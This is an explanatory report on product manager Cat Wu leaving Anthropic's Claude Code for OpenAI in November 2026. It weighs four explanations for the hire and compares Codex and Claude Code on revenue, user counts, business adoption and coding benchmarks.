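# Cat Wu's move from Anthropic to OpenAI and the competition over AI agents

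## What happened, and who and what is involved

Cat Wu is a product manager who led product work on Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, from its time as an internal prototype until the autumn of 2026. In early November 2026 she joined Anthropic's rival OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to lead product management for its Core Products group. Both companies build large language models and want to turn them into agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, a web browser or email, instead of only answering questions. Product managers work with engineers and designers to decide what a product should do, who it is for and what to build first. Their job changes seldom make news, but Wu's did because Claude Code had become one of Anthropic's most important products and OpenAI sells a direct competitor.

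### The move

Wu's last working day at Anthropic was Friday 30 October 2026. On Tuesday 3 November she announced on the social network X that she had left, and the next day that she had joined OpenAI. Many reports date the second announcement to 5 November because of the time difference. 凤凰网科技's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code负责人宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026), an early story from the technology desk of a Chinese news portal, went online at 10:21 on the 5th in Beijing, which was 18:21 on the 4th in San Francisco. A profile by 王 (2026), *刚刚，Claude Code产品一姐加入OpenAI*, mistakenly treats 30 October as still to come. The Chinese business site 界面's *前Claude Code产品负责人宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) and the Israeli site mako's *ניהלה את הכלי הכי חשוב בתעשייה ועורקת למתחרה* (2026) both place her last day in the week before the announcements.

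Cat Wu announced that she was joining OpenAI five days after leaving Anthropic. When someone on X asked whether she would now take six months off, she answered "post agi!" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a still hypothetical kind of AI that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can.

OpenAI confirmed the hire and Anthropic declined to comment, according to mako. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted Wu's announcement and welcomed her. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on its reasoning models, congratulated her underneath.

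Wu had left Anthropic once before, in 2025, when she spent about two weeks at the coding startup Cursor. This time she left about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. The Hong Kong financial daily 信報 counted three senior departures from Anthropic in under two weeks in its article *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*.

### The job

An OpenAI spokesperson described the role to Business Insider, an American news site, and 凤凰网科技 relayed the details. Wu leads product management for the core products team. She works with Nick Turley on products for businesses and with Ashley Alexander on products for consumers, and she reports to Thibault Sottiaux, known as Tibo. Most coverage of the appointment relies on this statement and Wu's own posts, so agreement among outlets is not independent confirmation.

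Wu's new colleagues were also fairly new in their posts. The Key Executives described a reorganisation in May 2026 in which OpenAI merged ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, and the API (which outside developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software) into a single core product team. Sottiaux, who had led Codex, took charge of core product and platform, and Turley, who had run ChatGPT, moved to the enterprise side. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Brockman was in charge of overall product strategy. If this structure was still in place in November, Wu joined two levels below OpenAI's president, in the team that builds the products Turley and Alexander take to their respective customers.

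It is less clear which products she runs. The spokesperson's statement to Business Insider named her group and her colleagues but did not list any products. Three weeks later, on 27 November, *Claude Code 灵魂人物，开始反思 Vibe Coding 的未来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reported that she had directly taken over ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API. The sentence does not attribute this to OpenAI, and the three names are exactly the three parts of the merged team, so it may well be an inference from the name of her group. That inference is reasonable, since whoever leads product management for a group has some say over everything the group makes. But Sottiaux runs the same group, and Turley and Alexander have claims on the same products, so "directly" probably overstates her control. On the evidence so far, she leads the product managers who work on ChatGPT, Codex and the API, but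 OpenAI has not said how much she decides about each of them.

### Agents, harnesses and the products on both sides

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in ordinary software, usually called a harness, that can do those things.

Suppose a programmer types that a website's login page has stopped working. The harness passes that message to the model with standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a short description. The model might output a request to search the code for the word "login". The harness runs the search and appends the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces the next step, which might be a request to open one of the files. Later steps might change a line in that file and run the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error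 message to the text too, and the model's next output is usually an attempted fix. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

Every action in that loop passes through the harness. The people who design the harness choose which tools, files and networks the model can use, how much of the earlier work the model receives again, and what appears on the user's screen. They also decide which actions run immediately and which wait for a permission prompt, a request that the user approve the action first. Deleting a folder might need approval even if reading one does not. Two products that use the same model can therefore feel quite different to use, and one can be much riskier. Someone in Wu's line of work can influence the harness more than any other part of an agent, since researchers do most of the model's training.

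Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads, writes, runs and tests software. Anthropic released it in February 2025 as a research preview, an early version for people willing to tolerate flaws. It first ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work by people who do not program. A user can give it a folder of documents and ask for a finished spreadsheet or report. Wu was responsible for both products, and 界面 also lists Claude Tag among the Anthropic products she helped develop.

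OpenAI has a similar line-up. Its coding agent, Codex, was first released in the spring of 2025, a couple of months after Claude Code's preview. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is a version of Codex for office work inside ChatGPT. The introduction to Latent Space's *Codex from 0 to 10M Users* (2026), a podcast interview with OpenAI's core product engineering lead Akshay Nathan, gives a commercial reason for adapting a coding tool to office work, which is that roughly a hundred times as many people use code as can write it. The technical reason is that small programs can do a lot of office work. An agent can write a script to extract figures from forty invoices into one table, and the person who asked for the table only cares that it is right.

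OpenAI also has dots, personal agents that it announced on 29 September 2026. They are always on, so they can start work without a new request from the user. They resemble the original coding tools less than the other products do. With Claude Code or Codex, a person normally types a task and sees the result soon afterwards, but a dot may act while its owner is asleep or has forgotten that it is running.

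Wu's products at OpenAI correspond fairly closely to those she ran at Anthropic, with Codex matching Claude Code and ChatGPT Work matching Cowork. The exception is ChatGPT, which has a larger audience than anything she ran at Anthropic.

### How Wu came to Claude Code

Wu worked in software engineering and then venture capital before joining Anthropic, and 王 gives the fullest account of her earlier career. She studied computer science at Princeton from 2013 to 2017, with an exchange at ETH Zurich, and as a student made a shared whiteboard app, Scratchwork, with classmates. She then spent a year in a technical job at YouTube before moving to Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. As an early employee and product engineer there, she worked on products for business customers and on expanding the company's operations. In 2020 she joined Dagster, a startup that makes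 software for managing flows of data, as head of engineering for its commercial product, Dagster Cloud. From October 2021 to August 2024 she was a partner at the venture capital firm Index Ventures, where she invested in business software, data infrastructure, developer tools and AI startups.

In 王's account, Wu's four years at university and her next three jobs, about eight years in all, were mainly technical. Product management became her main occupation only at Anthropic, which she joined in August 2024. 爱范儿's shorter account says she led products at YouTube and Scale AI, which makes her sound like a lifelong product executive.

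Wu joined Anthropic as product manager for the research product team, not to work on Claude Code, which was then a small tool for the company's own staff. She used early versions of it to build a tool for analysing user feedback, environments for testing models, and experiments in reinforcement learning, a training method in which scores for a model's attempts at tasks shape its later behaviour.

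Her farewell post on 3 November centred on one of those experiments. According to 信報's rendering of the post, she recalled using Claude Code two years earlier to build a reinforcement learning environment, which combines tasks, tools for attempting them and an automatic way to score the attempts. Such environments are awkward to build because a model can learn the wrong thing from an error in the scoring. Wu spent dozens of hours steering Claude Code and wrote no code by hand. The experiment worked, and she was hooked and joined the team.

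Only Wu has described this episode, and people like to tell this sort of story when they leave a company. Still, the dozens of hours she mentions suggest that the early tool needed almost constant direction from someone who could tell good code from bad, and that her technical training mattered even though she typed none of the code.

Later in the post, which 凤凰网科技 summarised, she compared the tool's first versions with the current ones. At first, users had to approve most actions by hand and mainly used it to answer questions about code and write tests. By the time she left, it could build new products and carry out large migrations, in which a company moves a whole body of software to a new language or framework. She also thanked the Claude Code team and users.

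Boris Cherny, an engineer, created Claude Code, and Wu became its product manager while it was still a prototype. Broadly, he designed and engineered the agent while she worked on turning it from an internal experiment into something companies would pay for, though they led its growth together and went to Cursor and back together. Wu also did much of the public explaining. 快科技's *OpenAI挖走Claude Code核心操盘手！前产品负责人Cat Wu正式加盟* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes her as an important early promoter of the tool on social media, and mako calls her one of the people most closely associated with it there. This visibility makes it hard for outsiders to separate what she contributed from what she presented on behalf of a team.

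By February 2026, Claude Code had a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $2.5 billion. That was over twice the level at the start of the year, according to Anthropic figures in 快科技.

### What she wrote about OpenAI

Wu's second post, on 4 November, was partly a compliment to her new employer. Foreign newsrooms translated it within hours, but their versions differed. In 信報's version, she told OpenAI's staff that they had shown the world that scaling works and had brought AI to more than a billion people. Among AI researchers, scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and saying that it works means that models keep improving as a result. OpenAI bet on this early, so the remark would be praise for its research. In 快科技's version, she credited the company with proving that AI is feasible on a large scale, which is closer to praise for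 its reach. That version also has her saying that OpenAI has always regarded excellent products as central to its mission, a natural point for a product manager to single out.

Sources also differ on whether the figure of a billion users is monthly or weekly. mako gives it as monthly users, while OpenAI claims more than one billion weekly active users, along with 2.5 million businesses. The two figures are compatible, because weekly users are also monthly users, but the weekly figure is the stronger claim.

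Wu wrote that she looked forward to working with Sottiaux and his team, and with OpenAI's product managers, on agents that support people and their teams and leave them in control. 界面, mako and 凤凰网科技 all mention both the support and the control. 信報 mentions only the support, using a Chinese phrase for escorting and protecting someone, and mako's Hebrew verb similarly means to back someone up. Two versions also give a purpose, which was to leave people more time for the parts of life and work that they love.

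## Four explanations of the hire

Wu has said what she admires about OpenAI, but not why she left Anthropic. She and the two Claude Code engineers who left just before her all spoke well of Anthropic and gave no specific reason for going, according to *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, an article from the Chinese business and technology site 钛媒体. Neither she nor OpenAI has disclosed who approached whom, how long they talked or what OpenAI is paying her.

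Outsiders have therefore had to guess. Wu may have joined OpenAI to reach its very large audience. OpenAI may have hired her to catch up with the products she used to run. The timing, just before Anthropic's stock market listing, may mean she left because of money or trouble inside the company. Or the move may matter much less than the coverage suggests.

### Reach

The audience explanation is the closest to Wu's own words. She praised OpenAI for its billion users and its commitment to good products. The implied argument is that someone who has spent two years working out how agents should behave can reach far more people with that work at OpenAI. Wu offered this as praise rather than as a reason for moving, so treating it as her motive takes a small inference.

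Anthropic's priorities make the inference more plausible. Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny in January: "For Anthropic, we're an enterprise AI company." He said it also builds consumer products but focuses on organisations. Anthropic tried out new abilities on technical customers through Claude Code before extending them to other people. A product manager who cared most about non-technical users might find that order slow.

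OpenAI can offer agents to people who already use ChatGPT. Sottiaux is at the centre of a plan to turn ChatGPT into what Fortune called a "super app", a single interface for the company's main products. OpenAI itself writes that new capabilities have "a direct route to customers through products they already use".

Peter Steinberger gave a similar reason when he joined OpenAI in February. In the announcement that Fortune (2026) quoted, he called the company the best place to "continue pushing on my vision and expand its reach", even though his agent, OpenClaw, already had a devoted following. But almost anyone joining OpenAI could mention ChatGPT's audience, so these two statements are weak evidence of what either person wanted most.

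### The two meanings of scaling

Wu's remark that scaling works could be praise for OpenAI's larger models or for its larger audience, and the two readings imply different jobs.

If she meant models, much of her work will be planning for abilities they do not have yet, because a product designed around today's model starts to look dated when the next one arrives. Wu worked this way at Anthropic. Lenny's Newsletter interviewed her in April 2026 and listed among the topics the need to build products that do not fully work yet, so that they are ready when a better model makes them work. *Cat Wu*, her speaker profile for the AI Engineer conference, describes how she repeatedly asked new models to add a table tool to Excalidraw, a drawing program. They failed for months before the team had a feature it could demonstrate live.

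As models improve, a team also has to reconsider what to remove. 钛媒体 reported that Thariq Shihipar, one of the engineers who left shortly before Wu, described in July how the Claude Code team had cut its system prompt by more than 80 per cent for a new generation of models. The system prompt holds the agent's standing instructions, and instructions that helped a weaker model can hinder a stronger one. At OpenAI, this work would require access to unreleased models and close ties to the researchers who train them. Wu would have to judge which workarounds a new model had made unnecessary and which checks on the agent should stay even so.

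A larger audience would need more teaching. Programmers found uses for agents largely by themselves, while consumers did not really know what to do with OpenAI's earlier ones, according to *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet*, an interview with Sottiaux. He wants to start with a small task ChatGPT can do for a person and move on to bigger ones as that person's confidence grows. He hopes users will then show their friends and families. In that job Wu would spend her time choosing the first tasks and setting defaults that most people will never change.

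She would also have to think harder about cost. An agent runs the model again at every step, and Anthropic's business customers pay for the work their agents do. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told The Associated Press in an interview published by PBS that most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

Sottiaux's account of the earlier agents connects the two meanings, and Wu could easily have meant both. He said the agents came "too early", because the models were not reliable enough and OpenAI had to heavily restrict what the agents could do. So OpenAI could not make much use of its audience for agents until the models improved. The company says that improving the models also depends on the audience, because revenue from growing use pays for more research and computing power.

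### Catching up

Commentators infer that OpenAI hired Wu to catch up with Anthropic, drawing on what OpenAI's executives have said about their competitor. Nobody at OpenAI has publicly given that reason. Sottiaux welcomed her on X and joked "CatGPT" in the comments.

Earlier in 2026 Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call". The Wall Street Journal reported her remarks, and Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* summarised them. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, and she wanted the company to "nail productivity", particularly for business customers. Quartz attributed Anthropic's position among companies and developers largely to Claude Code and Cowork. OpenAI had been working on a video generator, a web browser, hardware and shopping features.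 Former employees said that its strategy was confused and that computing power moved unpredictably between teams.

If Simo's diagnosis was right, part of OpenAI's problem was choosing what to build, which is a product manager's job. Wu had helped make those choices for the products that were beating OpenAI's. By May, OpenAI was making Codex the foundation of its consumer and business products instead of a separate tool for programmers, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences*. Wu had already followed a similar path from Claude Code to Cowork.

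The overlap extends to particular projects. 钛媒体 reported that Anthropic combined Claude's chat and Cowork features in September 2026, while Wu was still there. Around the time she left, OpenAI told some users by email that it would soon start a small test of combining chat and Work in ChatGPT. Wu presumably knows what confused users when Anthropic combined its features.

Commentators disagree about how significant this is. 凤凰网科技 said only that her experience might help OpenAI's core products and agents. Three weeks later, 爱范儿 went much further and said Sottiaux had collected a ready-made Claude Code team. Austin Lau, Anthropic's first growth marketing employee, announced his move to the Codex growth team on the same day as Wu. Shihipar announced his on 26 November. The fourth person on the list, Anthony Morris, created Claude Code's desktop version, but the report of his move came from a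 leaker on X and he had not confirmed it.

"Ready-made team" is an exaggeration for a product manager, a marketer and one or two engineers, especially when Cherny is still at Anthropic. The cluster of hires suggests that OpenAI wanted people with experience of Claude Code in particular, although colleagues also tend to follow one another to new jobs. The biggest gap in the catching-up explanation is the lack of evidence that OpenAI was still behind in November. In August it was still fighting a perception that it had lost ground to Anthropic, according to Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026), but perceptions can take a long time to reflect changes in products.

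### Timing and money

Commentators have mostly hinted at this explanation. 王 wrote that people were bound to wonder why a star product leader would leave for a rival so close to the listing, but did not elaborate. 钛媒体 raised the obvious objection in a heading, asking whether the people leaving no longer wanted the money. By this reasoning, someone who cared mainly about money would have waited for the listing.

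That objection is weaker than it looks, because employees of technology companies usually keep shares they have already earned when they leave. They can leave a few weeks before a listing and still profit from those shares, and a new employer can offer them more shares. OpenAI was preparing for its own listing, so Wu could in principle benefit from both companies. However, nobody has published her terms at either company, and she has denied that the timing of share sales affected her decision.

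In late November, an X user made a bolder accusation, telling Shihipar that people who truly believed in safe AI would not switch companies and that he had really moved for the money. Shihipar replied that he believed in a race to the top and that a single dominant company was good for nobody. 爱范儿 dismissed this as dignified public relations. Shihipar's argument is at least a coherent reason for someone who agrees with Anthropic's aims to work for its competitor, since Anthropic's own leaders use "race to the top" to mean competition that pushes companies towards safer practices. Wu has not given it as her reason, and we can learn little about her from the exchange.

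The timing might instead point to trouble at Anthropic. 王 counted four important departures from Claude Code since June, including Jenny Wen, who led design for Claude and Cowork. 爱范儿 also lists four people, but its list covers those who reportedly went to OpenAI, so it includes Lau and leaves out Wen. Adding the two lists together would count Wu twice.

OpenAI had a similar run of exits before its own planned listing. Semafor reported in August that the longtime executive Brad Lightcap was leaving, after the heads of ethics and safety systems and a former head of mission alignment. People also move in the other direction. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, joined Anthropic in May to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training models. Anthropic's approaching listing may have influenced when Wu left, but she had already left once without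 one, for a brief move to Cursor.

### Small effect

*Claude Code负责人跳去OpenAI，产品会不会受影响？* (2026), a column on the Chinese finance portal 新浪财经, states the sceptical view most plainly. According to a notice at the end, AI generated the text from public information, so it is not evidence that any particular expert holds the view. The reasoning is still sensible. Claude Code depends on Anthropic's models, a large technical organisation and business customers won over a long period. A mature team has ways of coping when a manager leaves, and Anthropic had announced no change to its product plans.

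Wu's account of Anthropic offers some support. In her April interview with Lenny's Newsletter, she discussed why Claude's personality was central to its success and how a shared mission removed the friction that slows most large organisations. She could not take either to OpenAI. A product leader who was very effective where everyone agreed on the goal might get less done in a company with more products and more people with a stake in them.

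The view also fits Brockman's belief that computing power will ultimately decide the AI race, which Kantrowitz (2026) asked him about in the podcast interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Brockman also expects the interface to eventually give way to a persistent agent that acts on the user's behalf. If he is right about both, a product manager may have less to shape. But he welcomed Wu publicly, and an agent with hardly any interface still needs someone to decide what it may do without asking.

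The 新浪财经 column is mainly about whether Claude Code will survive Wu's departure. It is much less sceptical about OpenAI's gain from her arrival, and says that someone who worked on a competing product will certainly help to refine OpenAI's. Claude Code could carry on well while Codex improved faster than it otherwise would have. The later moves also weaken the argument that teams matter more than individuals, because part of the team moved too.

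### Where the explanations part

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Wu may have wanted a larger audience while OpenAI wanted her experience with Claude Code, and the listing may have affected the date. OpenAI's plans also leave room for both reach and catching up. 钛媒体 reported that in the May reorganisation Brockman called for a single product experience combining ChatGPT and Codex, and wanted to compete for consumers and companies together.

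The clearest conflict is between the small-effect view and the belief that Wu can help OpenAI close a gap. Even then, OpenAI could have hired her for that purpose and turn out to be wrong. Reach and money compete as accounts of her motives, but people often change jobs for both, and no public evidence could establish how much each mattered to her. The factual assumptions behind the explanations are easier to check:

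1. **How far behind was OpenAI?** Catching up is a good explanation only if Claude Code and Cowork still had a meaningful lead in November. If Codex had already closed most of the gap, OpenAI probably wanted Wu for what came next.
2. **Does reach turn into use of agents?** People who ask ChatGPT questions may have no wish to hand it a task. If few of them do, the audience that Wu praised is worth much less to someone who builds agents.
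3. **What can one person carry to a rival?** Judgement about which features to build can move with her, but Claude and most of her former colleagues cannot. The small-effect view depends on how much of Claude Code's success came from each.
4. **Does control over agents survive at mass scale?** A programmer can read the changes a coding agent has made and reject them. Someone who has given an agent access to their email may not know what to check, and Wu has said that she wants to leave that person in control too.

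## How far OpenAI trails Claude Code

When OpenAI hired Wu, it was well behind Anthropic in revenue from businesses, but its models were about as good. It is harder to tell whether Codex trails Claude Code as a product, because Anthropic has given a revenue figure for Claude Code but no number of users, while OpenAI often announces how many people use Codex but outsiders have to estimate its revenue.

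### Revenue

The most recent public revenue figure for Claude Code alone is still the run rate of more than $2.5 billion that Anthropic gave in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported that the whole company's run rate was then $14 billion. An analyst whom Morningstar interviewed for *How Anthropic makes money*, before Anthropic's prospectus became public, still used the February figure.

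A run rate is often one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $2.5 billion means that Claude Code was earning about $208 million a month, not that it had ever earned $2.5 billion. The difference is large in a fast-growing business. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). Its revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion, according to prospectus figures in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The run rate was about double 2025 revenue, but far too low as a guide to 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half alone.

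*Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates Codex's annualised revenue at $1 billion in January 2026. Claude Code's $2.5 billion is two and a half times as large, but that figure is from February, after revenue had more than doubled in a few weeks, so Claude Code began January below $1.25 billion. Depending on which week in January the Codex estimate describes, the two products could have been nearly level or already far apart.

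Any estimate of Codex's revenue also depends on how much of each subscription is counted towards Codex. Panto, a software vendor whose blog collects statistics on Codex, lists plans from free to $100 a month and upwards, including the $20 Plus plan. Someone on the Plus plan may use ChatGPT every day but Codex for only an hour a week. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own subscriptions, but they matter less to it because about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage.

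Company totals are more reliable, although they cover much more than coding agents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* gives a nine-month total of $33.24 billion, which agrees with the quarterly figure after subtracting revenue from the first half.

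OpenAI has filed for its own listing confidentially, so comparable accounts are not public. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's blog, puts OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, which is close to Panto's figure of $2 billion a month. Neither source is strong, but OpenAI would have had to triple its first-quarter revenue by the third quarter to match Anthropic, so moderate errors in these figures would not matter.

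Anthropic's accounting may exaggerate the difference somewhat. About 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic records the fees it pays such partners as a sales and marketing cost, which suggests that its revenue includes money it later passes on. A company that subtracted those fees first would report less revenue from the same sales.

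It is unknown how much of the $17 billion came from Claude Code. In February, Claude Code made up about 18 per cent of the company's run rate. The same share of third-quarter revenue would be $3 billion, or a run rate of around $12 billion. This estimate assumes the share has not changed since February, but it could have risen as companies gave Claude Code longer tasks, or fallen as Cowork and other products grew.

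### What the heaviest users spend

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the American stock market regulator on 26 October, gives a more direct view of what coding agents are worth. Among users of Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organisations, those who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5 per cent of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month.

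The summary above the 华尔街见闻 article wrongly says that Enterprise users with Claude Code spend 20 times as much as ordinary ones. The text underneath correctly limits this to the top 5 per cent. If 100 people use Claude Code and five of them spend $1,500 a month each, the group's average depends on the other 95. If they spend $75 each, the average is about $146, or twice the figure for people without Claude Code. If they spend $700 each, the average is $740, or about ten times that figure. Anthropic's two numbers are consistent with either case.

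A small group of heavy users can be worth a great deal. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, treats the $75 figure as a sign of how little most office workers do with Claude so far. On that reading, Anthropic is far ahead among programmers at large companies, but the market for office agents is still open to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

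Chat subscriptions have less revenue potential than agents. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that only 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users were paying consumer subscribers in February. Agents earn more where customers pay by usage. Willison thinks this is why Anthropic and OpenAI both raised prices in April and tied business customers to the new rates instead of steep discounts.

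Those price rises make revenue a poor measure of quality. Some of the growth after April may have come from customers paying more for the same work. A better product can also bring in less revenue. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, so a customer who kept doing the same tasks would pay Anthropic less.

High spending can also become a weakness. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that an early Anthropic investor was worried about companies noticing how much they spent on Claude. It also cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 per cent of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. Such customers are the most likely to try a cheaper competitor.

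### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the months before Wu left. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts growth at about 45 per cent over three months. That figure and the first-half total imply that revenue had multiplied by about two and a half in the previous quarter, from roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss, after making its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter.

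Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, blames the slowdown mainly on the models. He says people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data when they use its Fable models, and claims that customers generally use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

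If he is right about the models, some of the spending on Claude Code could move to Codex within months, regardless of which harness is better. But his evidence is mostly what users were saying at the time, and Anthropic had not lost its customers, since it still grew by 45 per cent in a bad quarter. The slowdown suggests that OpenAI had become a serious alternative, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI had caught up.

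### Users

OpenAI's strongest numbers are its user counts, all of which originally came from the company. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reported the March count, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gave the June count. The September count appeared in 新浪网's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's developer conference.

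| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | about 600,000 | Codex | Digital Applied |
| March | 1.6 million | Codex | Kahn |
| April | over 4 million | Codex | Digital Applied |
| June | over 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 新浪网 |

The jump from 5 million to 35 million is partly due to a change in what OpenAI counted. In July it launched ChatGPT Work inside an app that already had an enormous audience, and it then added that product's users to Codex's. Some people presumably use both. The September number therefore doesn't measure how many people used Codex to write software, and it is better compared with Claude Code and Cowork combined than with Claude Code alone.

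Even the June number includes people who are not programmers. OpenAI said that about 20 per cent of users were knowledge workers, such as analysts who use Codex to make reports and spreadsheets, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. That leaves around 4 million developers. Digital Applied had described all 4 million users in April as developers, which was probably an overcount.

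OpenAI also had reasons to make the count grow and to publicise it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised to reset users' limits each time Codex gained another million weekly users, up to 10 million. A reset gives existing users more free capacity and a reason to come back that week. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) judged that the June report was meant to win back attention from Claude, especially Cowork. These incentives don't make the numbers false, and a promotion alone can't explain a rise from 600,000 to 5 million in about five months.

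Anthropic has published nothing equivalent. In February it said that Claude Code's weekly users had doubled since the start of the year, but it didn't say how many there were. Its prospectus has no daily or monthly user counts for any product, nor the number of paying subscribers, according to 华尔街见闻. Anthropic says only that Cowork's adoption "outpaced" Claude Code's at the same age. Claude Code's early adoption is fairly easy to beat, because it was then a new terminal tool for programmers from a company with no comparable product, whereas Cowork arrived after Claude Code had become well known.

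The lack of user counts fits Anthropic's reliance on heavy use by businesses, since it has little to gain from announcing that it has fewer users than ChatGPT. It treats the computing cost of free users as a marketing expense and leaves out individual subscribers when it calculates how much existing customers have increased their spending. By that calculation, customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic may still have more professional programmers using its agent every day than OpenAI does, but nobody outside the two companies can check.

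Public data on the software does not settle the question either. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, counted 16.1 million weekly downloads of Codex from npm, a public store of software packages. That is about three downloads for every weekly user OpenAI was reporting. Automated systems often download a package again each time they run, so the count does not show how many people use Codex. Amplifying also looked for Codex's mark in a sample of the 600 most recent public pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and did not find it. A tool with millions of weekly users was obviously producing code, either in private projects or without leaving the mark.

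### Business customers

Payment records avoid some of these problems because they show which companies pay. Ramp, an American firm that provides company cards and expense software, publishes an index based on its customers' spending. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers on that index in April 2026, Axios reported in June.

Anthropic's lead was small. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, a post promoting a company that tracks AI costs, gives 34 per cent for Anthropic and 32 per cent for OpenAI. It describes the first as a share of spending and the second as a share of subscriptions. Since Axios described a comparison of business customers, both figures are more likely to be the percentage of Ramp's customers that paid each company. A business can pay both, and one that pays $50 a month counts as much as one that pays $50,000.

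Ramp's figures could also understate Anthropic's lead. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the big cloud companies, and a business that buys Claude that way may have only a payment to Amazon or Google on its records. The index also covers whole companies, so it could count a firm that pays OpenAI only for chat the same as one with 500 programmers on Codex.

Surveys of large companies show a much wider gap. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Claude Code 54 per cent of enterprise coding in the second quarter. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Claude at 42 to 54 per cent and OpenAI at about 21 per cent. These figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so benefits when Anthropic looks dominant. They also probably describe Claude's models, not Claude Code, so they would include programmers who use Claude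 through other companies' coding tools.

The cost-tracking post reports a more extreme figure, with Anthropic accounting for 89 per cent of the tokens that the post's sponsor, CostHawk, recorded at businesses. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and companies usually bill by them. But businesses with alarming bills are the most likely to pay for a cost tracker, and Claude Code's heaviest users have some of the largest bills. Higher token use also doesn't necessarily mean more work done, since an agent may reread the same long file ten times.

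Developers' opinions also favour Claude Code. According to the post, 46 per cent of developers in a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, named it as their most loved tool. That measures enthusiasm, and people can love one tool while their employer pays for another. Also according to the post, the research firm Gartner named OpenAI the leader in May. Both results can be right, because analysts at firms like Gartner usually judge a supplier's strategy and its ability to serve large customers as well as the product.

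This evidence, all from mid-2026 or earlier, suggests that Anthropic had a clear lead in the spring among companies buying coding tools. It cannot show how the slower third quarter affected that lead.

### Models and harnesses

Anthropic had a substantial lead over OpenAI on coding tests in the second quarter. PitchBook reported that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, compared with 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In this test, a model must change real software so that it passes a set of automatic checks, and PitchBook called it the benchmark most closely related to real coding performance.

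Yet Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Mowshowitz says people disliked. Both accounts could be accurate. A model can pass SWE-bench Pro's checks even if a colleague couldn't maintain its code, it doesn't stop to ask when a request is unclear, or it changes files it was supposed to leave alone. People who use an agent all day care about those things, and the benchmark's scores mostly don't measure them.

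FrontierCode 2.0, a newer test from the coding company Cognition, gets closer by grading whether the person in charge of a project would accept the change. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1 per cent for Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison. Anthropic chose which models to compare, so this is weaker evidence than an outsider's ranking. Fable 5.2 also failed about half the tasks, which leaves OpenAI plenty of room to overtake it.

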